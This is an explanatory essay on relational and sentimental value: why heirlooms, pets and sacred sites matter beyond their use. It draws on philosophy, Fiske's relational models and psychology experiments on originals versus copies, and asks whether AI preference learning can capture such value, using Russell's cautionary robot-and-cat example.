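# Relational value: why objects matter to people beyond their use, and whether preference learning can capture it

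## What does it mean to value a thing for a relationship?

Relational value is the value a thing has for someone because of a relationship or history it is part of, rather than because of its usefulness or market price. It explains why a man keeps his father's watch after it has stopped running, and why a town may object to a car park on its old graveyard even when the developer offers a larger plot elsewhere. Philosophers, psychologists, anthropologists and economists have each studied parts of the subject. It has also come up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-2010s, partly through an example about a robot and a cat.

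In a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, so it puts the family cat in the oven. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell wrote that the robot did not recognise that the cat's "sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value". He predicted that one such incident would put the domestic robot industry out of business. According to Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, an account of one of his talks, Russell wants a robot that would first call the children's mother and ask whether cat was acceptable for dinner.

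The robot in the story could cook the cat without malice or even a factual error. In the version in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), it correctly infers that the pet is nutritious and misses only that its owners value it for social and emotional reasons. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines misalignment as behaviour that violates people's values even when the user means well, and separates bad plans from bad execution. A robot that crushes a bag of chips while picking it up has a good plan but grips too hard. Cooking the cat is a bad plan, so greater skill would not prevent the harm.

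Two other cases are similar to the cat. One is a ring that a woman inherited from her grandmother, which contains 150 euros' worth of gold. The other is a holy site where a community worships and has buried its dead. Unlike the ring, the cat is alive and has interests of its own. The ring may matter to only one person, while the site matters to thousands, some of whom have never seen it. In all three cases, an outsider can point to a substitute that would do the same job (a cat from the shelter, a ring of the same weight, a plot of the same size with a better building on it), but the people concerned would still feel they had lost something.

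### Four ways to value a ring

A ring that belonged to its owner's grandmother can matter to her because she can wear it, because it would sell for roughly the price of its gold, because it is beautiful, or because it was her grandmother's. Changing one fact at a time shows that these values are separate. If the gold price doubles, the ring's market price rises but its other values stay the same. If the owner's fingers swell, she can no longer wear it, but she has no less reason to keep it. If a jeweller melts it down and recasts it in a more elegant shape, it becomes more beautiful, but she may well feel that the jeweller has destroyed it.

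Suppose, finally, that she learns that the real ring went down a drain years ago and that an aunt quietly bought an identical one. Her ring weighs, fits and looks the same as it did the day before, but it lacks the history she thought it had, and most of what she cared about is gone. In *On Sentimental Value*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Gaïa Vu Ngoc makes the same point with a grandmother's necklace, which would have no sentimental value if it had turned up in a shop. The value depends on facts outside the object. Vu Ngoc cites the philosopher Guy Fletcher's list of such facts: the thing belonged to, came from, went to or was used by a person or animal within a relationship of family, friendship or love.

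Sentimental value, in this sense, is the part of relational value that concerns loved people, animals and significant experiences. A souvenir magnet can have it because it reminds its owner of a trip, even if no other person is involved. The holy site has relational value of a wider kind, because a member of the community may revere it without having any personal memory of it.

These attachments are common. Vu Ngoc reports a study that asked people which three items they would save from a burning house once everyone was safe. About a third of the answers were photos, gifts, heirlooms and similar items, while others included computers, money and identity papers. The fire was imaginary, so the figure measures what people think they would save, which may differ from what they would actually save.

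Philosophers say that a thing has final value when it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Medicine is valuable as a means to health, which on most views is valuable for its own sake. The ring reminds its owner of her grandmother, and Vu Ngoc grants that keepsakes serve as reminders and help people understand who they are. But if reminding were the ring's whole value, a good photograph could replace it. People do not usually treat keepsakes that way, which is some evidence that they value them for their own sake. It is harder to settle whether they are right to do so. On one popular definition, a thing has final value only if it is fitting to value it as an end. Vu Ngoc describes an overly sentimental person who treasures objects because of a love that is itself out of proportion, yet it would be odd to tell her that those objects have no sentimental value. Philosophers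 have several competing accounts of what makes such things irreplaceable.

A thing is fungible if another item of the same kind, or money, can replace it without loss. Banknotes and petrol are fungible. Fungibility depends on who is valuing the thing. A gold dealer would accept the same weight of the same metal in place of the ring, but the granddaughter would not accept any other ring.

Economists measure what a thing is worth to someone in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give to get it, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would take to part with it. A stranger's WTP for the ring might be 150 euros, or a little more if the workmanship is good. The granddaughter's WTA might be 5,000 euros, or there might be no sum she would take. If a thief took the ring, she could not pay more to recover it than she could raise, but her means do not limit the sum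 she might refuse for it.

A voluntary sale happens only when a buyer is willing to pay at least as much as the owner is willing to accept. The granddaughter's ring therefore never comes to market, and most rings that are sold come from people who care less about them or badly need the money. This makes sales records a biased sample of how much rings mean to their owners, especially where relational value is highest.

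### Fiske's four models of social relations

To understand why a ring takes on the value of a relationship, we partly need to understand relationships themselves. The anthropologist Alan Page Fiske developed an influential theory of relationships from fieldwork in a village of the Moose people in Burkina Faso. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality* (1992), he argued that people in every culture organise most of their social life with just four mental models.

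In communal sharing, people treat the members of a group as equivalent and do not track who gives or takes what, as when a family eats from one pot. Authority ranking puts people in a linear order, as in an army, where superiors have privileges and also a duty to look after those below them. In equality matching, people keep a balance and know how far off it is, so friends who take turns hosting dinner can say whose turn it is. Market pricing works by ratios and rates, as with rent. Fiske (2025) stresses in *Meaning to Relate* that market pricing need not be selfish; it also includes punishment in proportion to the crime.

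The models describe relations between people, but things can become part of those relations. Fiske wrote in 1992 that some objects become so closely associated with particular persons that they "embody the relationship". He put relics, heirlooms, keepsakes and wedding rings under communal sharing, and gave a saint's bone, a great-grandmother's wedding veil and a lover's sweater as examples. Land can also embody a relationship. Among the village Moose, no individual can sell land and nobody rents it, and Fiske observed that ground where a group's ancestors lie can acquire a "semisacred status". This account covers the ring and the holy site. The cat fits less neatly because, although Fiske said that people extend communal sharing to nonhumans, his examples are mainly religious ones, of gods, spirits and ancestors.

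Relational value can come from rank or exchange as well as from communal sharing. A crown, for example, marks rank. In the Kula, an exchange system in Melanesia, men make long and dangerous sea voyages to give their partners shell necklaces and bracelets of no practical use, and later receive gifts of equal worth. They also barter ordinary goods, but keep that trade entirely separate. A Kula shell matters because of the relationships it passes through, yet its holder is supposed to give it away, so valuing a thing for a relationship does not always mean wanting to keep it.

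Fiske also gave each model a mathematical structure. Communal sharing specifies only who belongs together. Authority ranking adds an order, equality matching adds differences that people can add and subtract, and market pricing adds ratios. Market pricing therefore has what mathematicians call the Archimedean property, meaning that for any two goods in the same market, some quantity of the first is worth at least as much as one unit of the second. In Fiske's example, enough kola nuts are worth more than any horse. This principle is undefined in the other three models. If he is right, the family's way of relating to the cat provides no answer to "how many dinners is the cat worth?", not even a very large number.

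Common Cause Foundation's *The special theory of relationships* imagines a mother who hands her child an invoice for years of food and clothing on the child's eighteenth birthday. The invoice would be bizarre even if every line were accurate. Psychologists have studied stronger reactions of this kind to taboo trade-offs, in which someone offers money for something sacred.

The theory's fourfold classification is better supported than the claim that the arithmetic of prices has no meaning outside markets. In 1992 Fiske could cite fieldwork and 19 experimental studies, with subjects from five cultures, but he did not try to prove that the mathematical structures held in each area of life, because precise enough data rarely existed. By 2025 he could cite hundreds of experiments by many researchers, and evidence that infants recognise three of the models before they can speak, though nobody had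 yet designed a study to test infants on the fourth, market pricing. Fiske also says that people rarely use one model alone. For example, a family that would never sell its cat may still decide that an operation costs too much, and people insure their heirlooms.

### Learning from choices

The robot in Russell's story needs some way of finding out what the family values. One way is preference learning, which uses a person's choices to estimate a model of what they want. A machine can then act on that model. The choices may be ordinary behaviour. In what Russell calls inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches its owner grind beans and heat milk every morning and infers that the owner values coffee at that hour. The robot should learn to help the owner get coffee, not to want coffee itself. The choices may also be answers to a direct question. Developers of language models show people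 two outputs, ask which is better, and use many such answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats fitting the reward model as fitting a statistical model of choice, much as an economist might do with shoppers.

Builders start from people's choices because the alternatives are worse. A programmer can add a rule against cooking the cat only after thinking of that case, and will overlook others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that outside artificial settings such as chess, there is very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly. He proposes that machines start out uncertain about what people prefer and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about it. Asking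 people to put numbers on their values does not work well either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons are often easier and more reliable than scores. Evidence about behaviour is also plentiful. In an essay for Edge, Russell pointed to the mass of writing and film that records what people do and, importantly, what others think of it.

Preference learning can go wrong because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and their actions can misrepresent their aims. In Russell's example, a person who loses a chess game did not lose on purpose. Fitting a single score also assumes that one number determines what a person prefers, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls a strong assumption. This approach looks much like Fiske's market pricing, in which people reduce everything relevant to one measure, although a reward model's score is not a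 price. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) says that most earlier models of this kind were built without regard to whether they captured how people decide.

Relational value may also be hard to learn from people's choices because the most informative choices may never take place. A robot that watches the family feed the cat and keep it warm sees roughly what it would see if a farmer were fattening a pig for slaughter. The family has never had to decide whether to eat the cat, the granddaughter has never put the ring up for sale, and the community has never sought buyers for its burial ground. Books and films can fill some of this gap, since they contain plenty about how people feel about cats, but they contain nothing about this particular ring, whose history perhaps two people ever knew. It is therefore an open question whether people's choices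 carry enough information for a machine to learn what such things mean to them.

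## What makes an heirloom or a pet irreplaceable?

In the early twentieth century, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, apart from its relations to anything else. A perfect copy therefore has the same intrinsic value as the original, so the identical ring that the aunt bought in secret would be worth as much as the one that went down the drain. Any extra value in the grandmother's ring could only be instrumental, such as a power to bring back pleasant memories. Fletcher (2009) argues in *Sentimental Value* that Moore's influence helps explain why philosophers have seldom discussed keepsakes.

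Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that Moore's contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value mixes up two distinctions. Final and instrumental value differ in whether we value a thing as an end or as a means. Intrinsic and extrinsic value differ in whether a thing's value comes from its own properties or from its relations to other things. A thing can therefore have final value because of its relations to other things. Korsgaard's examples include a mink coat and a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people choose partly for their own sakes but would not choose if they were useless. Shelly Kagan added the example of a pen that Abraham Lincoln had used. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen added Napoleon's hat and a gun that a soldier fired at Verdun.

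The ring is more like the hat than the frying pan, because the relation to the grandmother is itself what makes the ring valuable. Fletcher points out that the pan's usefulness is only a condition of its final value. We admire the pan for its enamel, provided that it also cooks.

Some philosophers who side with Moore say that only states of affairs have final value. On their view, the fact that a ring the grandmother wore still exists is good, rather than the ring itself. Her wearing it is part of that fact, so the value is intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this reverses the explanation, because it is hard to see why the ring's existence would be good unless the ring itself were good. Fletcher adds that people ascribe sentimental value to pebbles, ties and bicycles, not to facts about them. This is a point about what people mean, and Fletcher accepts that it leaves open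 whether objects really have such value or there is no sentimental value at all.

### Fletcher's definition

Fletcher defines a thing as sentimentally valuable if and only if it is valuable for its own sake because of certain relations. For example, it may have the kind of link to a loved person or animal that Vu Ngoc cites, or someone may have used or acquired it during a significant experience.

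The grandmother's ring clearly has sentimental value. The aunt's duplicate may have it too, because she bought it for her niece out of kindness, but that value would come from the aunt, and the niece might take years to see it that way. The cat is harder to place. Its collar could have sentimental value after it dies, but the cat itself takes part in the relationship rather than serving as a reminder of it. It would be strange for a family to love its cat only because a late grandfather had brought it home. The holy site belongs mostly to a wider class, which for Fletcher also includes war memorials and historical documents. These have final value because of their connection with important people and events, whether or not anyone loved them.

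Fletcher does not explain why some of these relations create value and others do not. A grandmother's ring usually has sentimental value, while her electricity bills usually have none, although both belonged to her.

Fletcher says that sentimental value can arise only from a relationship with largely positive feelings, so a purely commercial relationship, such as one between employer and employee, cannot produce it. But the value can outlast the feelings. A divorced man may still treasure a book his former wife gave him in their first year together, even if the two now dislike each other.

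Suppose instead that a son keeps the watch of a father who beat him. If the relationship was never largely positive, the watch has no sentimental value on Fletcher's account. Yet the son may be unable to throw it away, and he would not feel the same about any other watch. The clause about significant experiences might seem to include the watch, because Fletcher does not say that the experience must be good. A simpler answer is that a thing can matter because of its history without being good. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, notes that historical significance need not be positive, and that revulsion can be the right response to an object connected with oppression.

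### Do only the feelings matter?

A sceptic may say that the ring has no value of its own, and that only the comfort and pleasant memories it causes are valuable. Fletcher doubts that any argument can conclusively refute this view, but thinks it fits badly with how people treat keepsakes.

The ring's owner would not accept a photograph in its place, and she would probably refuse even something that comforted her slightly more, which does not seem unreasonable. A large enough benefit would probably change her mind, but this shows only that the ring's value has a limit. If she did make the exchange, she could still reasonably regret losing the ring, whereas someone who swaps a ten-euro note for a twenty has nothing to regret, because they have more of the same thing. People also keep things that are painful to have. A man may keep his dead dog's lead by the door, knowing that he would be less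 unhappy without it, and he does not seem to be making a mistake.

A more careful sceptic could say that keepsakes serve some other purpose, such as honouring the dead. Fletcher considers someone who gives up a dead relative's heirloom to fund a charity the relative supported. This might honour the relative better than keeping the heirloom, but the giver could still reasonably regret losing it.

These arguments are better evidence about how people value things than about what is valuable. The sceptic can grant that people treat keepsakes as ends and reply that they are wrong to, as a miser is wrong about money. *Experiencing Values in the Flow of Events* (Gilliand, 2021) recounts the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott's answer to a similar worry about nature: love begins in the mind of the person who loves, but it does not follow that what they love is their own feeling. The secretly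 replaced ring supports the same conclusion. For years the replacement gave the granddaughter all the comfort that the original would have given. If only feelings matter, she lost nothing until she learned the truth, and whoever told her did the damage. Most people would say that she had lost the ring years earlier without knowing it. A determined sceptic can reject that judgement, but doing so makes the theory much less plausible.

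An object's final value, meaning its value for its own sake, does not explain why nothing can replace it. Many people think that pleasure is good for its own sake, yet one pleasure can make up for another. A person can also regard a thing as irreplaceable without valuing it for its own sake. In *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, Tenen (2022) imagines that Candace loses a ring her partner got from a grandmother. Candace cares about the ring only for her partner's sake, but she still has to find that very ring.

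### Why a substitute fails

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen kept the same eraser for his whole academic career. He wrote that he would hate to lose it even if he could replace it with one of the same worn shape and dingy colour. He valued the eraser because of its special relation to him, which he called personal valuing. He also described particular valuing, in which a person values an existing thing as the particular valuable thing it is, even without a personal tie to it.

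Cohen was arguing against utilitarianism and similar theories, which treat objects as containers for value. If only the value inside matters, we should always be willing to destroy one object to make a better one. Cohen defended a conservatism about existing value, the view that we have some reason to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. If an artist finished a painting five minutes ago, there is already a reason not to scrape off the pigment and use it for a better picture, though other reasons may outweigh it. Cohen allowed that a conservative could think it right to demolish a building to make way for the greatest building ever, and still be distraught that the old one was gone.

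Matthes objects that particular value makes too many things irreplaceable. If you pick a bunch of flowers from a field of equally beautiful ones and a child steals it, you can pick another bunch and have nothing to regret, although every stolen flower was intrinsically valuable. Cohen also gave no good reason for leaving umbrellas out. Umbrellas are as distinct from one another as paintings are, so if being a distinct bearer of value counts, it should count for both. A defender of Cohen could reply that he was mainly concerned with destruction, not replacement. Matthes accepts the distinction, and agrees that burning one of two equally valuable Warhol prints could be very bad even if either print could replace the other. That reply gives a reason to preserve things, but it does not explain why no other eraser would have satisfied Cohen.

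The same difficulty comes up when someone asks why the family loves this cat and not the healthier one next door. Answering "because it is this cat" only identifies the cat. Niko Kolodny, whose work on love Matthes draws on, argues that a shared history can be a reason for love. The family has fed this cat for nine years, and it has slept on their beds. A clone would have the same coat and perhaps the same temperament, but it would not have spent those years with them. This history is part of why the family loves the cat, though what they love is still the cat itself.

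### Can two rings share a history?

Matthes argues that valuing an object for its history does not necessarily make it irreplaceable. On Matthes's definition, an object is irreplaceable only if every plausible substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way. Everything has a unique history, even an umbrella, so having one is not enough; the difference in history has to make a difference in value.

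An object can matter for its history and still be replaceable. If several family heirlooms matter because they belonged to a great-grandmother, they may all matter in exactly the same way. A collector may want a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played and not mind which one. Matthes also imagines a world in which objects split like cells, so that a man admiring his grandfather's ring suddenly finds himself holding two. Both rings were on the grandfather's finger, so either could replace the other, but the man would still value them for their history. An object can also be irreplaceable for reasons other than its history. Nothing could replace the last umbrella on Earth, but people would value it for keeping off the rain.

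According to Matthes, historical value is special because it gives us a connection with the past that nothing else can. The desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence connects us with the eighteenth century, which we cannot visit, because the desk was there. In the same way, wearing a ring that was in her grandmother's kitchen connects the granddaughter with a place she cannot go back to.

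A critic could say that whether an object is replaceable depends on how finely we describe its value. A brooch will do if the granddaughter wants "something of my grandmother's", but not if she wants "the ring my grandmother wore at her wedding". Matthes answers that she needs a reason for the finer description. Someone who keeps every object he has ever touched has mistaken differences between objects for differences in value. This seems right about hoarders, but it depends largely on an account of which events matter. It also means that an owner's refusal to accept a substitute does not settle whether the object is irreplaceable, including in studies where psychologists offer people copies of things they love.

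Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, gives a different test. A thing's value is irreplaceable when it rests on properties that nothing can newly acquire, which Bradford calls unreinstantiable. Michelangelo is dead, for example, so there will never be another ceiling that he painted. These properties do not have to be valuable in themselves. No new chair can be made in the seventeenth century, but a seventeenth-century chair may be valuable because it is an antique, and newer chairs can become antiques in time. The theory therefore does not need a separate basic value for everything that Michelangelo, Monet or Fred Astaire ever touched.

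Bradford sets aside personal cases, such as a drawing by a four-year-old that only her parents have special reason to keep. But the test extends easily to the ring. While the grandmother was alive, she could have worn a second ring for ten years and given it a similar history. After she died, no other ring could gain such a history. This would explain why an ordinary possession can suddenly become precious when its owner dies.

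Bradford holds that an object's value is irreplaceable only if a property that nothing new could acquire is central to that value. This answers the objection that every object has some such property. Even a sunset depends on particular specks of dust, each with its own path through the atmosphere, but other dust would have made it just as beautiful. By contrast, the dirt on an early nineteenth-century Shaker chair was left by two centuries of household use, and fresh dirt would make the patina a fake. Bradford does not say exactly how central a property must be, and accepts that irreplaceable value may be more common than we think, since even a sunset that someone watches with a dying friend could have it.

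Matthes and Bradford seem to disagree about whether historical things are irreplaceable partly because they ask different questions. Matthes asks whether anything that exists now could take the thing's place, while Bradford asks whether anyone could make a new one. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive. If two of them are valuable in the same way, neither is irreplaceable for Matthes, because one can stand in for the other. For Bradford, they all have irreplaceable value because nobody can make another, and that value increases as fewer survive. Bradford might take a bullet for the last Stradivarius, but not for one of several. Similarly, a woman who loses one of her grandmother's six rings may have others that mean as much to her, but no new ring can bring the number back to six.

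Neither account makes irreplaceable things priceless. In 1944 the writer Harold Nicolson said that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if it meant the death of his sons, because the irreplaceable matters more than the replaceable. Matthes finds this distasteful, not least because it implies that his sons were replaceable. Bradford imagines a demon who will destroy a mediocre painting by Thomas Kinkade unless you live on thin gruel for the rest of your life. The painting is irreplaceable, but you may let it go. In the same way, a family could be right to sell the ring to pay for an operation and still have lost something that the operation does not give back. (Some philosophers hold that refusing to price certain things is part of valuing them, which is a separate claim.)

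### Contact with value

These accounts do little to explain why the ring should matter more to the granddaughter than to anyone else. In *Touching the Good*, Lovett and Riedener (2025) argue that you should care more about your own childhood home than about equally good houses elsewhere because you are in contact with its value, meaning that either the value shows itself in your life or your life shows itself in the value.

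Contact in this sense is narrower than cause and effect, because it requires one thing to manifest another. When a fragile vase shatters, the shattering manifests its fragility. If you then go into debt to pay the owner, the fragility helped to cause your debt, but the debt does not manifest it. Similarly, your fond memories of your own welcoming house manifest its tendency to make people feel at home, but not the same tendency in a house on the other side of the world. Contact can also involve a person's traits manifesting in an object, as when a mathematician's patience and skill show in a proof.

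This fits the case of the cat well. Its affection is part of the family's evenings, and their care has kept it healthy. A cat from the shelter has no such place in their lives on its first day. It may come to matter just as much, but as a second cat they love rather than a replacement for the first.

Lovett and Riedener prefer their view to one that locates the value in the relationship itself. If you treat an old neighbour like a stranger, they say, your main failure is that you do not value her, not that you do not value your relationship with her. The ring is a difficult case for their view. A childhood home can be cosy whoever grew up in it, but most of the ring's value comes from having been the grandmother's. Contact with that value cannot explain why the ring matters to the granddaughter if the value already consists in the ring's connection with her family. One could reply that she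 is in contact with her grandmother's generosity, which shows in the gift, but that works less well if she found the ring in a drawer after the funeral.

Lovett and Riedener's account also considers only your present life. If you visited Massachusetts as a small child and nothing of it remains in you, you have no special reason to care about it. The same seems to follow for a ring from an ancestor you never met. They could answer that valuing something good is itself a form of contact, as when someone takes up a football team and comes to admire its play, so you can make the ring significant by caring about it. That answer would bring them closer to the view they reject, that things matter to us simply because we care about them, although they would still require the thing to be worth caring about.

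Matthes (2015), in *Impersonal Value, Universal Value, and the Scope of Cultural Heritage*, observes that anyone might value Niagara Falls for its grandeur, but it would be worrying if a stranger treasured Matthes's grandfather's ring because of whose it was. Much cultural heritage lies between these cases. A holy site, for example, matters to more people than the ring does, but perhaps not to everyone. Matthes proposes asking how many people have reason to value a thing and what their reasons are, instead of sorting things into personal and impersonal. A community may value a site because its ancestors are buried there, while an archaeologist may value it for what the graves contain. Both may have good reasons, but they value different things, so moving the finds to a museum would satisfy only the archaeologist.

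### Is relational value a third kind of value?

Conservationists used to give two main reasons for protecting nature: it is useful to people, or it is valuable in itself. In *Why protect nature?*, Chan, Balvanera, Benessaiah and colleagues (2016) called for "a third class of values", which they named relational values and defined as "preferences, principles, and virtues associated with relationships". IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, wrote in its 2019 Global Assessment that a shift to inclusive, bottom-up environmental policy would require including relational values.

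James (2022), in *Against Relational Value*, agrees that some things matter in ways that neither usefulness nor value for its own sake captures, but thinks philosophers already have a better name for this than "relational value". His example is Oak Flat, an area of crags and oak woodland in Arizona that is sacred to the San Carlos Apache. A mining company planned to extract the copper beneath it, and the mine was expected to leave a crater two miles wide. Wendsler Nosie Sr., a former chairman of the tribe, called the place "part of our identity as a people". If Oak Flat were only a means to certain benefits, any place that provided them equally well could replace it. Nosie's description suggests that it is part of something valuable, the Apache's sense of who they are. James calls this constitutive value, the value a thing has as part of a valuable whole. If Oak Flat is essential to that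 identity, no other land can replace it.

James also thinks that the term "relational" is misleading. Contrasting relational values with intrinsic and instrumental ones suggests that the other two do not depend on relations. But a tool's value depends on its relation to a purpose, and Korsgaard and Kagan had argued that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations. He also doubts the evidence that the concept is useful. Sarah Klain and colleagues asked Costa Rican farmers, tourists in Costa Rica and residents of coastal New England how far they agreed with 21 statements. The researchers counted agreement that plants and animals are like "kin" as a sign of relational value, and concluded that appeals to such values might help conservation. James replies that without a settled account of what relational values are, it is hard to know what a survey of them has measured.

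Baard (2024) goes further in *‘Relational Values’ is Neither a Necessary nor Justified Ethical Concept* and argues against the concept itself. If relational value includes preferences, principles and virtues, it means little more than "value", and its parts can conflict. If it is a new kind of value, the case for it usually assumes that anything without intrinsic value must be a mere instrument. Korsgaard's distinctions already allowed for other possibilities, such as the extrinsic final value of Napoleon's hat. Baard also thinks the concept fails to distinguish important relations from minor ones. Reindeer herding on particular land is essential to Sámi culture, whereas Baard's memories of the forests near a childhood home may be part of Baard's identity but don't support a similar collective claim.

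Defenders can answer that the label is useful. Gilliand describes a study of people living near the Otún River in Colombia, who explained the river's importance in terms of heritage, spiritual experience and a sense of place as well as money. A category for such reasons may stop officials from ignoring them. Gilliand grants that other labels could serve the same purpose, and prefers to argue that value arises in the relation itself, before there is a separate person who values and a separate thing to be valued. This would make relational value a new account of all value, not a third kind. But we can explain what the ring means to the granddaughter without this account, which requires relations to be more basic than the things they relate and still doesn't show which relations matter.

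James and Baard make the stronger case on whether relational value is a third kind of value. Their objections do less damage to the plainer sense of the term, the value a thing has because of a relationship or history. This sense describes where the value comes from and leaves open whether people treat the thing as an end, as a means or as part of a whole. That difference can matter in practice. If Oak Flat is a means to recreation or income, a company can try to compensate the Apache with other land or money, but if it is an essential part of who they are, a company that offers this misunderstands what they would lose. Even then, Baard notes, constitutive value mainly obliges people to take it into account. It is not enough by itself to determine whether a mine should go ahead.

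## Do people accept replacements for pets and keepsakes?

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom found that young children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as the blanket or soft toy they slept with, than for a favourite toy. They showed the children what looked like a real copying machine but was a conjuror's cabinet, into which an accomplice behind a screen slipped a second toy to match the first. Philosophers who write about perfect copies mostly rely instead on their own reactions to imaginary cases.

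Gelman and Echelbarger (2019) review this and later studies in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*. Children who had no attachment object brought another toy from home and tended to choose the copy, presumably because a toy from a copying machine was exciting. Four- and five-year-olds with an attachment object strongly preferred the original. Accounts differ on how many refused to let the experimenter put it in the machine. Gelman and Echelbarger say that most did, while Hood, in the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, says that a quarter did and that most of the others wanted the original back.

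Hood and Bloom's second study helps to rule out the possibility that children refuse only because the machine looks dangerous or the copy might be imperfect. Six- and seven-year-olds watched the machine copy a metal spoon that had supposedly belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, and they often valued the original more than the copy. They did not prefer the original when the spoon was special only because it was made of precious metal. If they had just distrusted copies, they should have preferred the original in both cases.

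Children also seem to understand that an attachment is personal. In a study that Gelman and Echelbarger describe, three-year-olds preferred their own scuffed, discoloured toy to a new one of the same type, but thought that the researcher would rather have the new one.

Adults vary more than these results might suggest. In *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine adults who were each attached to an object, usually a soft toy. Five were attached to that particular object and the life they had shared with it. One woman would have accepted a replacement for her plush aubergine if it had the same shape and feel. The other three valued their object mainly as a link to a story or another person, as with a keychain from a friend. The sample is tiny and came from university communities, but it suggests that affection for an object doesn't reliably predict whether its owner would accept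 a copy.

### Memory, resale, essence or touch?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people prefer originals. An original may bring back memories, or its owner may expect to sell it for more. People may also believe that it has an essence, an invisible quality that a copy would lack. In a more specific version of this belief, called contagion, a person's qualities pass into an object through touch.

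Toronto Metropolitan University's *Presents with presence* distinguishes a family heirloom's "memory value", its power to remind people of loved ones and past events, from its "essence value", the sense that it carries a previous owner's presence. The two are hard to separate in an heirloom. Most experiments that try to tell the explanations apart use celebrities' possessions, because participants have no personal memories attached to them and researchers can vary who the owner was.

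*Celebrity contagion and the value of objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011) compared three explanations for why people value celebrities' possessions: association with the celebrity, market demand and contagion. In the first experiment, people considered possessions of famous and unknown people, some admired and some disliked. *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects* (Chan, Jin and colleagues) calculated effect sizes from the published statistics. The owner's moral character accounted for about 22% of the variation in how much people valued the item, and fame for about 5%. Fame had a very large effect on how much demand people expected from other buyers, and moral character strongly affected whether they wanted physical contact with the owner.

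The second experiment varied how much contact a celebrity had had with an item and how much other buyers wanted it. People were less willing to buy an admired celebrity's item when the celebrity had had less contact with it. Stronger demand from other buyers made people more willing to buy an item, even if they despised the celebrity, so resale value clearly matters. But demand did not detectably change how pleasant people thought the item would be to wear. More contact made an admired person's clothes seem more pleasant to wear and a despised person's clothes less so. Expected profit cannot easily explain this effect of contact, because a buyer could resell a sweater without wearing it.

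Real auctions show a similar pattern. In *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, Newman and Bloom (2014) studied sales of items that had belonged to John F. Kennedy (1,297 items), Marilyn Monroe (288) and the fraudster Bernie Madoff (489). These counts come from Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity*. Three people who did not know the hypothesis rated how much the owner had probably touched each item. Kennedy's and Monroe's possessions sold further above the auction house's estimate when the raters expected more contact. Madoff's showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Contact made no difference for items that sold for more than $10,000, most of which were jewellery.

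The auction results fit both contagion and association. Kennedy would have touched his fork more than a picture on his wall, but the fork also gives a more intimate sense of his daily life. Newman and Bloom therefore asked 435 people what they would bid for an imaginary sweater that had belonged to a celebrity. If they admired the celebrity, they bid 14.5% less for a professionally sterilised sweater and 8.9% less for one they could never resell. If they despised the celebrity, they bid 17.2% more for a sterilised sweater.

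These figures count against resale as the whole explanation, since people still offered over 90% of the usual sum for something they could never sell. They also suggest that contagion, the idea that an invisible trace of Monroe remains in the sweater, doesn't account for most of the price, since sterilising the sweater lowered bids by only about a seventh. Part of the remaining price was the value of an ordinary sweater. But people may also care that Monroe wore it, which sterilising doesn't change, even if they don't believe that anything of her is left in the wool.

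Other evidence makes touch look less essential. Chan and colleagues cite research by Rosanna Smith and colleagues on the Beatles' *White Album*. About three million early copies had serial numbers, and those with lower numbers sold for more, although the Beatles probably never handled any of them. If contagion can work without touch, it is hard to distinguish from caring about an object's history.

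The central experiments also need independent replication. Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication of the 2011 study when they planned theirs. Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, approved their plan for a study of 1,200 people before they collected any data. Chan and colleagues left out the original's third experiment, which used an indirect prompt to try to make people more sensitive to contagion, because its effects were much weaker and similar "social priming" experiments have often failed to replicate.

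### Originals and copies in India and the United States

Most of this research comes from Britain and North America. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 241 American and Indian adults, who were asked to imagine a machine that made perfect copies. Each participant considered one object and learned its market value. They estimated what the original and the copy were worth, and rated how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the three answers into a score out of 100.

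| Object | Americans: original / copy | Indians: original / copy |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 / 29 | 60 / 49 |
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 / 39 | 70 / 57 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 / 44 | 73 / 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 / 49 | 76 / 44 |

Americans and Indians responded similarly to the bone and the rock, but Americans distinguished much more between the original and the copy when a particular person had made or owned the object. Among Indians, the difference for the sweater was small enough to be due to chance. Some of them may not have cared about Kennedy, so the researchers repeated the study with 609 new participants and a sweater belonging to each person's favourite living celebrity. This time Indians valued the original sweater more than the copy, but the gap was still larger among Americans.

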